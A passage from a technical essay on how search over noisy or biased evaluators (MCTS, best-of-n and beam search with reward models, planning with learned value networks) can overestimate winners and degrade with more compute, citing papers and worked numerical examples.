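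Another compromise keeps two values at each node. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues did this in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014). They averaged the playout results as usual, backed up the evaluator's scores separately by minimax, and used both to guide the search. This strengthened play in Kalah (a form of Mancala), Breakthrough and Lines of Action.

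### What averaging loses

The mean of a subtree isn't its value under best play. Suppose the program considers a move to which the opponent has ten replies. One refutes the move and the other nine lose, so the move is worth 0 under best play. If a perfect evaluator scores each reply once, the average is 0.9. The selection rule will then send more simulations to the refutation, but the average will fall only as fast as the refutation's share of the visits grows. The refutation needs more than half of all visits before the average drops below a safe alternative worth 0.5. Minimax would value the move at 0 as soon as it had scored the refutation.

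Chess has many such traps. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) noted in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* that attempts to repeat MCTS's Go success in chess had failed. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier work arguing that MCTS tends to misjudge positions where the opponent has a short forced win.

The problem can also occur without an opponent. James and colleagues used MCTS to find the highest point of a function between 0 and 1 by repeatedly choosing the left or right half of an interval. Each simulation picked random halves until the interval was tiny, then returned a 1 with probability equal to the function's value there, so the scores were noisy but unbiased. On the left half of the range, the function oscillated very rapidly between 0.5 and 1. On the right half, it was smoother and peaked at 0.85. The best points were on the left, but an interval there averaged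 only about 0.82 until the search had divided it very finely, so the smooth peaks on the right looked better. After 50,000 simulations, the points the search chose had an average value of only 0.67. James and colleagues suggest that the search spent too long on the right and, when it switched, had too few samples on the left to find a good point.

### When more search leads to worse moves

Lookahead pathology is the name for cases where searching further makes decisions worse. In the early 1980s Beal, Nau and Pearl found it in minimax, using artificial games in which each final position was a win or a loss independently of its neighbours. This was a puzzle, because deeper search clearly helped in real chess. Later work, which Nguyen and Ramanujan review, found that the effect is strongest when positions have many moves, the evaluator can return only a few distinct values, and nearby positions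 differ a lot in true value. In most real games, nearby positions have similar true values, and building that similarity into artificial games was enough to remove the pathology. (Similar true values help a search. It is similar errors that hurt an average.)

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in MCTS. They designed artificial games called critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. In a lost position, every move loses. With γ = 0 nobody can make a mistake, and with γ = 1 every winning position has exactly one right move.

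In the simplest case, γ = 1 and every position has two moves. The program is winning, so one of its moves keeps the win and the other loses. For each move, the table gives the share of positions at each depth below it that are truly winning for the program.

| Depth below the move | Winning move | Losing move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
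| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 33.6% | 33.2% | 0.4 points |

The gap halves at every level, because each player's mistakes fill both subtrees with a similar mixture of wins and losses. Deep in the tree, the two averages are almost the same even if the evaluator is perfect. More generally, with b moves per position, each extra level multiplies the gap by

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

An imperfect evaluator adds noise. Suppose its errors are unrelated, which is the best case for cancellation. Each new level has b times as many leaves, so the noise in their average shrinks by a factor of √b. If k√b is less than 1, the gap shrinks faster than the noise, and a search that explores all moves evenly gets worse as it grows. With two moves per position, k√b is 0.71 for γ = 1, 0.78 for γ = 0.9 and 1.06 for γ = 0.5. This rough calculation predicts that more search hurts at the two higher critical rates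 and helps slightly at the lowest. With ten moves per position, the values are 0.32, 0.60 and 1.74, so the contrast is sharper.

The experiments broadly agree. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and ran MCTS for 10 to 100,000 iterations. To imitate a realistic evaluator, they drew each position's score from the scores that Stockfish gives to won or lost chess positions before any lookahead. With γ = 1, accuracy fell as iterations increased, regardless of the number of moves per position, the evaluator or the amount of exploration. With γ = 0.9, it fell mainly when there were many moves per position and the search explored heavily. With γ = 0.5, the decline almost disappeared.

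They also proved that the pathology can occur with a perfect evaluator. For γ = 1 and a budget of N nodes, it does so whenever the exploration constant c is at least

√( N³ / (2 ln N) )

A constant this large makes the exploration bonus outweigh any difference between averages, so the tree grows level by level and the program's choice approaches a random guess. For N = 1,000 the bound is about 8,500, compared with √2 in the standard rule, so the theorem alone has little practical relevance. But in the experiments the pathology often appeared at much lower values of c, and heavy exploration produced it even when the program used the true value of every position.

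It isn't clear how often this happens in real games. When Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate critical rates in chess, 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9. However, the rate varies between positions in chess, while it is constant within each artificial game. MCTS also showed little or no pathology in the artificial games from the 1980s. Minimax doesn't reliably avoid the problem either, since alpha-beta search with an imperfect evaluator also got worse with depth in critical win-loss games, especially when γ was 0.7 or more.

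So a drop in accuracy as the number of simulations grows doesn't by itself prove that the reward model is biased, whether the program is playing a game or searching over a language model's reasoning. A better test is to run the same search with true values in place of the model's scores. If accuracy still falls, the search method is at least part of the cause.

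## How choosing the highest estimate turns noise into overestimation

After a search averages the scores under each action, it normally picks the action with the highest average. This choice adds its own error, because an action can rank first either because it is good or because its score happened to be too high. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even when every score is unbiased.

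### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and illustrated it with three options, each worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with independent normal errors of mean zero and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Ben-Haim explains in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020) that someone who fixed the choice before seeing any estimates would not be disappointed on average.

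The overestimation shrinks when the options are easier to tell apart. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the overestimation is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original paper understated the 0.54 figure as 0.22.

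A program can overestimate the option it chooses without choosing the wrong one. When three options are equally good, the overestimation is at its largest, but no choice can be a mistake. An inflated score does no harm by itself if the program only has to play a move, but it becomes harmful when the program reuses it, for example by passing it up the tree as the value of the position.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such reuse does in Q-learning, a method that learns a value for every action in every state. Each update takes the highest estimated value in the next state and writes it, slightly discounted, into the current one. Suppose n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by

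ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average, which is two-thirds of ε for five actions. The update copies this excess into the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. For a task with 60 steps, five actions and a final reward of 1, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that learning should fail once ε exceeds about 0.009. In their simulated robot task, one type of network often produced values that were too high by 10 or more, although no reward exceeded 1.

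A tree search that backs up the maximum chooses the highest estimate at every level, so overestimation builds up. Backing up the mean avoids most of this, but the search still chooses the highest estimate at the root. Thrun and Schwartz expected overestimation to be less of a problem in games than in navigation, because a game position usually has few good moves and the noisy estimates of good and bad moves overlap less.

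### How the overestimation grows with the number of candidates

For n equally good candidates with independent normal errors of standard deviation s, the overestimation is s times a number c(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. A common approximation is

s · √(2 ln n)

This is really an upper limit, and it has a short proof. Let M be the largest of the n errors and t any positive number. Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)]. That in turn is at most the sum of the n separate expectations, n·e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

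E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t·s²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln n).

| Candidates | Exact c(n) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The approximation is 40% too high for 10 candidates and still 15% too high for 1,000. The values in both columns grow slowly as the number of candidates increases. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.73 standard deviations.

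If the candidates' errors have correlation ρ, the shared part cancels when the candidates are compared, which multiplies the overestimation by √(1 − ρ).

### What repeated evaluation removes

With m independent rollouts per candidate, the noise in each average has standard deviation s/√m, so the overestimation falls to c(n)·s/√m. For 100 equally good candidates and s = 0.5, the winner's score is too high by 1.25 with one rollout each, 0.125 with 100 and 0.013 with 10,000. If the evaluator also adds 0.05 to every score, that 0.05 remains however many rollouts are averaged.

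Scattered error is worse, because selection exploits it just as it exploits noise, while repetition leaves it alone. If each candidate has its own fixed error, with standard deviation u across candidates, the overestimation is

c(n) · √(u² + s²/m)

With u = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the expected overestimation is 1.28 with one rollout each, 0.28 with 100 and 0.25 with 10,000. With 10,000 rollouts, almost all of it comes from the fixed errors.

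With a fixed budget, evaluating more candidates leaves fewer rollouts for each. Suppose a program can run B = n·m = 1,000 rollouts, with m rollouts for each of n candidates. The candidates' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise in a single rollout has standard deviation 3. The highest-scoring candidate then has an average score of c(n)·√(1 + 9/m) and an average true value of c(n)/√(1 + 9/m), where c(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws.

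| Candidates n | Rollouts each m | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.03 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.71 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.46 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

The best of these splits is 50 candidates with 20 rollouts each. With more candidates, the winner's estimated score keeps rising but its true value falls, because each candidate gets fewer rollouts, not because wide search is itself harmful. If each candidate always gets one rollout, adding candidates raises the winner's true value, from 0.49 for 10 candidates to 0.79 for 100 and 1.03 for 1,000.

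### A proposed limit on search width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that overestimation limits useful width even when there is no budget to divide. They study beam search over a language model's reasoning. The program keeps k partial solutions, generates k possible next steps for each, scores all k² candidates and keeps the best k. At k = 1, the model writes only one candidate, so the program makes no selection.

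In their model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s. One candidate is correct. The other n − 1 are wrong, and their true quality is lower by D. The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The best of the wrong candidates is a maximum, so its noise averages about s√(2 ln(n − 1)). Once this bonus exceeds D, the best wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. Setting the two equal gives the limit

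n̂ = 1 + exp( D² / 2s² )

The limit depends heavily on the scorer's quality. It is about 2.6 candidates when D/s is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. The paper also shows that if E, the part of D left after subtracting the bonus, is positive, the chance of a wrong choice is at most 1/(1 + E²/(2s²)).

Dalal and colleagues used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic. Three language models answered the questions at widths 1 to 4, with three random seeds per setting. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it; the search preferred low perplexity. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model (PRM) that estimates the probability that the latest reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

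| Model | Scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, wider search had no effect on Qwen's score and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the PRM, it raised all three models' scores by 3.4 to 8.9 points. This is good evidence that whether wider search helps depends on the scorer.

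It is much weaker evidence for the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure D or s for either scorer. They inferred that the maximum useful width was 1 for perplexity because no width helped, and at least 4 for the PRM because accuracy was highest at the largest width they could run. A test would need to estimate D/s first and then check whether the turning point falls where the formula predicts.

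Noise is also a poor explanation for the declines. A scorer that was pure noise would pick among the candidates at random, and a random pick is as likely to be right as a single sample, so accuracy would stay flat, as Qwen's did. If the drops for Llama and Mistral are real, selecting by perplexity must have favoured wrong steps over right ones. That is plausible, since the perplexity of a given text is fixed and is usually lower for familiar wording. But the drops are uncertain, at about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if the errors at the two widths are independent.

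Dalal and colleagues examined Mistral's biology answers, where accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.7%. In all 25 cases where width 1 was right and width 4 was wrong, the wider search ended with a better perplexity score. This is weak evidence about the cause of the mistakes, because a search that selects for a score will usually find better scores anyway. The more useful finding is that the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections, so the scorer barely separated them.

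### Does noise alone make wider search worse?

It does not, provided the candidates are independent samples from the same source and the noise is Gaussian and equally large for all of them. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this in two steps.

Let G(x) be the average true quality of candidates that score x. If every score has Gaussian noise with the same variance s², the slope of G at x is the variance of true quality among candidates with that score, divided by s². Variance is never negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises.

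An additional candidate replaces the current winner only if it scores higher. Because G never falls, the new winner's expected true quality is then at least as high as the old winner's. The winner's expected true quality therefore never falls as n grows, even though its score becomes more and more inflated.

Gui and colleagues prove this result for all log-concave noise, meaning noise whose log-density never curves upwards, which includes the Gaussian, Laplace and logistic distributions. They also show that for any other noise shape, there is some pair of true values for which a higher score can mean a worse candidate. The same argument works for playouts that end in a win or a loss, if every candidate gets the same number of playouts, because each extra win makes it more likely that the candidate is strong.

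This result and the limit n̂ start from different pools, so they don't contradict each other. Dalal and colleagues' pool always has exactly one correct candidate, so widening it adds only wrong ones. At n = 1 the pool contains only the correct answer and success is certain, so accuracy can only go down as n grows. The table compares this with a pool in which each new candidate has a 10% chance of being correct, with the same noise (D/s = 1) in both cases.

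| Candidates | One correct, the rest wrong | Random pick from that pool | Each correct with 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 76% | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 29% |
| 100 | 8% | 1% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.1% | 71% |

For D/s = 1, the formula gives a limit of 2.6 candidates, but accuracy in the last column keeps rising far beyond that. Even in the one-correct pool, the scorer is useful at every width, because it beats a random pick from the same pool by a factor that grows with width.

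The predicted decline therefore comes entirely from the assumption about the pool. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that several correct candidates would make selection easier, and they describe their limit, n̂, as a lower bound on the safe width. But if n̂ is a lower bound, exceeding it won't necessarily make search worse, so the paper's stronger claim that search degrades beyond n̂ doesn't follow.

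The one-correct pool is still realistic for some searches. A Go program that evaluates moves in order of the probability a policy network assigns them often has the best move among the first few. Adding the next 50 moves then brings in mostly bad ones, each of which could get a high score by chance. The proof doesn't apply here because the added moves tend to be worse than the ones already in the pool. A program could use the policy's probabilities to compensate, by requiring a higher score for less likely moves.

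### When some candidates are noisier than others

The guarantee also fails if the noise is larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a value of 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, and half are bad, with a value of 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. Among candidates that score above 1, 76% are good, but this share falls to 50% above 2 and 2% above 3. Very high scores come almost entirely from bad candidates, even though every evaluation is unbiased and all the noise is Gaussian. A wider search is more likely to find those scores.

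With 10 candidates, five good and five bad, the highest-scoring good one averages 1.58 and the highest-scoring bad one 1.16. With 1,000 candidates, the highest-scoring bad one scores higher on average, at 3.04 compared with 2.52 for the good one. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, illustrates the same reversal with charities, where an uncertain estimate of lives saved can put a weaker programme ahead of a better one.

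Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is Gaussian and its size depends on true quality, the winner's expected quality approaches whichever quality level has the most noise as the number of candidates grows. When that level is below average, choosing the highest scorer from enough candidates does worse than picking at random. In their simulations with noise that was largest for the worst candidates, the winner's quality clearly declined within 512 candidates in four of the six settings. One scorer that failed this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good average ranking does not rule out this failure.

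Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the turn comes. Let the scores of correct answers have standard deviation s_c and those of wrong answers a larger one, s_w. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( D² / 2(s_w − s_c)² )

Setting s_c to zero gives the same exponent as in Dalal and colleagues' limit, so their assumption that only wrong answers get the bonus from taking a maximum is much like assuming that only wrong answers are noisy.

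Yano and colleagues also measured the spread of real scores, using six reward models on three combinations of maths problems and answering model. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of the 18 cases, and n* depends heavily on how much larger it is. For one reward model on grade-school problems, correct answers had an average score of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, while wrong answers had an average of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5, which puts n* at about 125. On harder problems with a weaker answering model, the same reward model had variances of 19 for correct answers and 20 for wrong ones, and n* is too large to matter. Across all the problems, this reward model's accuracy still rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192, though it fell on some individual problems.

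Tree search itself makes the noise unequal, because it visits some actions far more than others. An action with four lucky rollouts can have a higher average than a better action with 900 visits, which is one reason to play the most-visited action rather than the one with the highest average. The selection rule also reduces the overestimation, since it gives more visits to a lucky action, whose average then falls. Fixed errors can also be unequal. A study of Atari games, by some of the same researchers as the beam-search paper, linked worse play from deeper search to errors of unequal size.

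### Heavy-tailed errors

Noise with the same distribution for every candidate can also undermine a search over many candidates if that distribution has heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, and how the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, average quality returns to that of an unselected candidate. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

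For example, a candidate that scores 20 could be worth 0 with an error of 20, or worth 1 with an error of 19. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as one of 20, so the candidate is almost certainly worth 1. If errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, an error of 19 is only 1.23 times as likely, so the score provides almost no information about quality.

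Kwa and colleagues call the return to average "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise attribute the difference between useless and harmful optimisation to the tail of the error. In a search over independent candidates with equal heavy-tailed noise, the winner is, in the limit, no better or worse on average than a random pick, but unequal noise can make it worse.

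Gui and colleagues calculated the best number of candidates to search when half of them are correct. It is 5 if the errors follow a t distribution with one degree of freedom, 11 with three degrees and 22 to 24 with five. They also prove that, as the number of candidates grows, even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings the quality of the top-scoring candidate back to average. If one score in 10,000 has such an error, the effect is nearly invisible until the search includes thousands of candidates. A test with 100 candidates therefore can't show that searching 100,000 would be safe.

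Real reward models don't seem to have very heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but a deliberate search for high-scoring strings reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. These results are for scores, not errors, though a light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward of the best of n answers can grow only as a power of log n. This limits how fast the score can grow but doesn't guarantee that true quality rises with it.

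The assumption most likely to fail is that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it does fail in practice, and suggest that this is why search against light-tailed reward models can still reduce quality. In their example, every score is unbiased and the noise is Gaussian, but only candidates of middling quality have any noise. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns middling candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case where large errors go with low quality. In that case, true quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the tail results alone would suggest.

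In Gui and colleagues' data on 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six pairings, all in code generation. The pattern did not appear in maths, science, general-knowledge or instruction-following tasks. Noise of any shape that affects all answers equally wouldn't be expected to produce it, because at worst such noise makes the highest scores uninformative. The pattern therefore points to an error that depends on the answer itself.

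## How search concentrates on what the reward model overrates

A reward model that is accurate on average can still badly overrate a few positions. A small search will probably miss them, but a large one will probably find some, and the selection rule will then keep selecting them. The bias b, a fixed number in the earlier formulas, can therefore grow with the search budget.

### Finding a rare error

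Suppose the evaluator badly overrates one leaf in a thousand, and these errors are independent. The chance that n leaves include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 leaves, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

The chance of finding a rare good plan follows the same formula. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a chain of states where one action out of ten moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A thousand random three-step plans have a 63% chance of including the only good one. With ten-step plans, the chance falls to one in ten million, and even a perfect evaluator can't help if every sampled plan is worthless. So a search may need many samples to find a good plan, but more samples also turn up more errors, and a high score alone doesn't show whether the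 program has found a good plan or an error.

One overrated leaf can decide the result if the program backs up the maximum, but it barely changes an average. Among 5,000 leaves, about five are overrated, and if each scores 0.5 too high, the average rises by only 0.0005.

But MCTS favors branches with high average scores. When the evaluator overrates a leaf, the score raises its branch's average, so the next simulations tend to go the same way and add the leaf's children to the tree. If the evaluator scores those children correctly, the average soon falls back and the error wastes only a few simulations. After one score of 1.0 and nine of 0.5, for example, the average is 0.55. If the children share the error, as they would when a Go network misevaluates a large group of stones, their scores keep the average too high, and the search can stay in that branch for as long as it runs.

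Clustering also makes a search less likely to find any bad leaves but more likely to find many at once, although the expected number among 5,000 leaves is still five.

### Where the simulations go

Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.1, but the evaluator overrates B by 0.15. A then averages 0.55 and B 0.60, so B appears better by 0.05. UCB1 will treat A as the inferior action, and the bound that Auer and colleagues proved limits A's visits to 8 ln N / 0.05², plus a small constant.

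The bound comes from the exploration allowance, √(2 ln N / N_A). Once A has had 8 ln N / Δ² visits, where Δ is the apparent gap, its allowance has shrunk to Δ/2. After that, A gets another visit only if one of the two averages is further from its expected value than its own allowance. By Hoeffding's inequality, such deviations add fewer than five visits on average, however long the search runs.

The table gives the bound as a share of all simulations. The last column is a rough estimate of the actual share, calculated from the visit counts at which the selection rule gives A and B equal totals.

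| Simulations N | Most that A can get on average | Approximate actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no useful limit | 36% |
| 10,000 | no useful limit | 19% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4% | 0.9% |

With a gap this small, the better action still gets over a third of the budget at 1,000 simulations, so allocation matters mainly in large searches. It matters in smaller searches if the evaluator's error is larger. With an apparent gap of 0.2, A's share is about 13% at 1,000 simulations.

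UCB1 concentrates visits on the higher-scoring move, as it should if the scores are right. Extra visits can correct a lead that came from luck, but they can't reveal a bias, because the new scores come from the same evaluator. Meanwhile, the tree under the better move, A, stays small, so the program is less likely to reach the later positions where A's advantage would become obvious.

The percentages are exact only for slot machines. Auer and colleagues' proof requires each action's expected reward to stay the same whatever has happened so far, though successive rewards need not be independent. Nodes inside a search tree don't meet this condition, because the scores that reach a node depend on choices made further down, and those choices change as the search gathers results. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), which extends MCTS to continuous actions, describes each node's rewards as depending on a chain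 of bandit problems below it.

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports a claim by later researchers that Kocsis and Szepesvári's original convergence proof for MCTS is incorrect because it relies on independence that trees don't have. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* replaces the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to N^(1/4)/√N_A. This bonus falls to the size of the gap Δ after a number of visits proportional to √N/Δ², so the less favoured action gets far more visits than under UCB1, though its share of the total still shrinks towards zero.

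### An average that rises with the budget

The same thing happens at every node below the root, so B's average score can change as the search grows. Suppose B leads to ten further actions, all truly worth 0.50. The evaluator has no random noise and scores nine correctly, but it gives 0.70 to the tenth and to everything below it. If the program chooses among the ten by UCB1, B's average is roughly as follows.

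| Visits to B | Share going to the overrated action | B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 15% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 73% | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.69 |

If A is worth 0.55 and the evaluator scores it correctly, the program initially ranks A higher but switches to B, the worse action, after about a thousand visits to B. It switches because the search moves its samples to the part of B's subtree that the evaluator overrates, so B's average approaches the highest of the ten scores even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Backing up a mean therefore delays the effect of an overrated branch but doesn't prevent it.

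In a two-player game, errors bias the search in both directions. At the opponent's turns, the search favours replies that lead to positions the evaluator scores as bad for the program, including positions it underrates. In a task with no opponent, such as controlling a robot, every choice favours a higher score, so single-player tasks are a good place to look for the effect.

### Positions outside the training data

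The error rate of one in a thousand was arbitrary, and assuming a fixed rate is probably too optimistic. Training makes a network accurate on the kinds of positions that players or programs visited in its training data, but not necessarily on others. Search tries other actions, so it reaches positions that were rare or absent in training. This mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

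It is enough for the errors there to be larger, even if they aren't mostly upwards, since selection favours the positive ones.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the shift directly. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules of the game. It learns a model that predicts the rewards of future actions, and runs MCTS inside that model. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then took positions from the agents' own play, listed every possible sequence of the next four or eight actions, and compared the predicted reward with the true one. In all three tasks, the prediction error grew as the agent became less likely to take a sequence.

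In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search using an early model may therefore find good play but not rate it as good.

Next, they tested how much this matters for search. MuZero normally uses a policy network to steer simulations towards actions the agent is already likely to take. They replaced it with a uniform policy and scored leaves by random playouts inside the learned model rather than with the value network. Without the policy network's guidance, search worked to some degree on the pole task but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network restored, more simulations improved the results in every task, although in Breakout search never beat the policy network acting alone.

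He and colleagues suggest that the policy network saves time by excluding moves that are probably bad, and also keeps the search where the model is accurate. In the pole task, simulations guided by the policy network did have smaller prediction errors than unguided ones. But a search held close to the agent's existing behaviour has less room to improve on it.

### Atari agents that played worse with search

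The MuZero experiments can't show the effect of value-network errors, because MuZero's learned model was also wrong and the free-search test left the value network out. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) had already tested this effect in *Improve Agents without Retraining* by giving the search an exact Atari simulator. Every future frame and reward was correct, and only the leaf values came from a network.

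The networks belonged to Rainbow agents, which combine several improvements to Q-learning and play many Atari games better than people do. Hallak and colleagues used them without further training. For each decision, their program expanded every sequence of actions to a fixed depth of up to four, added the network's value at the end, and took the first action of the best sequence. This is exhaustive search with a maximum backup, not MCTS, so it shows the effect of selection without UCB1's uneven allocation.

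Looking ahead often made the agents worse. In some games and at some depths, their scores fell to about the level of random play. The drop was largest at depth 1 and in Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions.

For example, in one Breakout frame the ball is falling and the paddle should move left. The network's values for the current frame rank Left first, but one step later the position after Left has the lowest value of the four, so the search chooses Right. Hallak and colleagues argue that the low value is reasonable because the agent is about to lose. The trained agent had rarely entered the other three positions, so the network's estimates for them were too optimistic, closer to what is normal in the game.

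Two measurements suggest that this frame was typical. The first is the Bellman error, the difference between the network's value for an action and the reward plus its value one step later. On average, this error was 1.5 times as large for other actions as for the agent's own choice in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. Hallak and colleagues also found that depth-1 search chose the same action as the agent in 18% of positions in Breakout and only 1.96% in Frostbite.

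Both figures are below chance, which is 25% for Breakout's four actions and 5.6% for Frostbite's 18. This doesn't prove that the network was biased against the agent's choices, since unequal noise would have a similar effect. If all actions were equally good and had independent normal errors in the measured proportions, the agent's own action would rank first 20% of the time in Breakout and 0.5% of the time in Frostbite.

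Hallak and colleagues based their correction on unequal noise. Leaves that follow the agent's own first action have errors with standard deviation s_o, and all other leaves have larger errors, s_e. The other actions also have more leaves between them. With four actions and depth 4, there are 64 leaves under the agent's choice and 192 under the rest. Both differences inflate the best score among the alternatives, so the program subtracts a penalty from every action except the agent's own. For A actions, depth d and a discount of γ per step, the penalty is approximately

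γ^d · [ √(2 ln A) · (s_e√d − s_o√(d−1)) − (s_e − s_o)/2 ]

The program estimates s_o and s_e from the Bellman errors at the first level of the tree, which cost nothing extra to compute.

With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth in all the games tested. At depth 4, they were often more than double the original agent's, and in BeamRider about five times as high. The uncorrected search did just as well only in Asteroids.

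This is good evidence that the search had useful information before the correction and that overrated leaves were hiding it. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because Hallak and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the penalty. A very large constant would reproduce the original agent, since no other action could overcome the penalty. The corrected search beat that agent, so it must have done more than reproduce it.

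The formula also doesn't easily explain why depth 1 was worst. Hallak and colleagues point to discounting, which gives the leaf values less weight in deeper trees. But with a typical discount of 0.99, four steps reduce that weight by only 4%. For four actions and errors in the same proportions as in Breakout, the unfair advantage of the alternatives grows by about a third between depth 1 and depth 4. A better explanation is probably that deeper trees collect more real rewards, which the theory leaves out by assuming they don't help identify the best action.

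Hallak and colleagues also trained new agents with the same kind of search, uncorrected, from the start, so these networks could learn from the positions the search led to. After two days of training, the depth-4 agent scored 17,929 in Asteroids, compared with 2,093 for the depth-1 agent, and 2,550 in Space Invaders, compared with 675. Scores in Breakout and Video Pinball improved less regularly. These results fit the explanation that the problem for the frozen agents was unfamiliar positions, not maximum backup itself.

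### Accurate dynamics, worse planning

Chang and colleagues show that the problem persists in current systems. They started from MR.Q, which learns to predict how the world changes but uses this only to help train its value function, not to plan. They added a planner that samples 512 three-step action sequences, scores each by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, and keeps the best 64. It then samples new sequences around those, for six rounds in all. The planner doesn't build a tree, but it concentrates on high scores much as UCB1 does.

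The table gives average results over ten training runs. The Gym column covers five simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and TD3, an older learning algorithm, gets 1. Higher scores are better on all the benchmarks.

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
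| MRS.Q (planning, minimum of ten value functions) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

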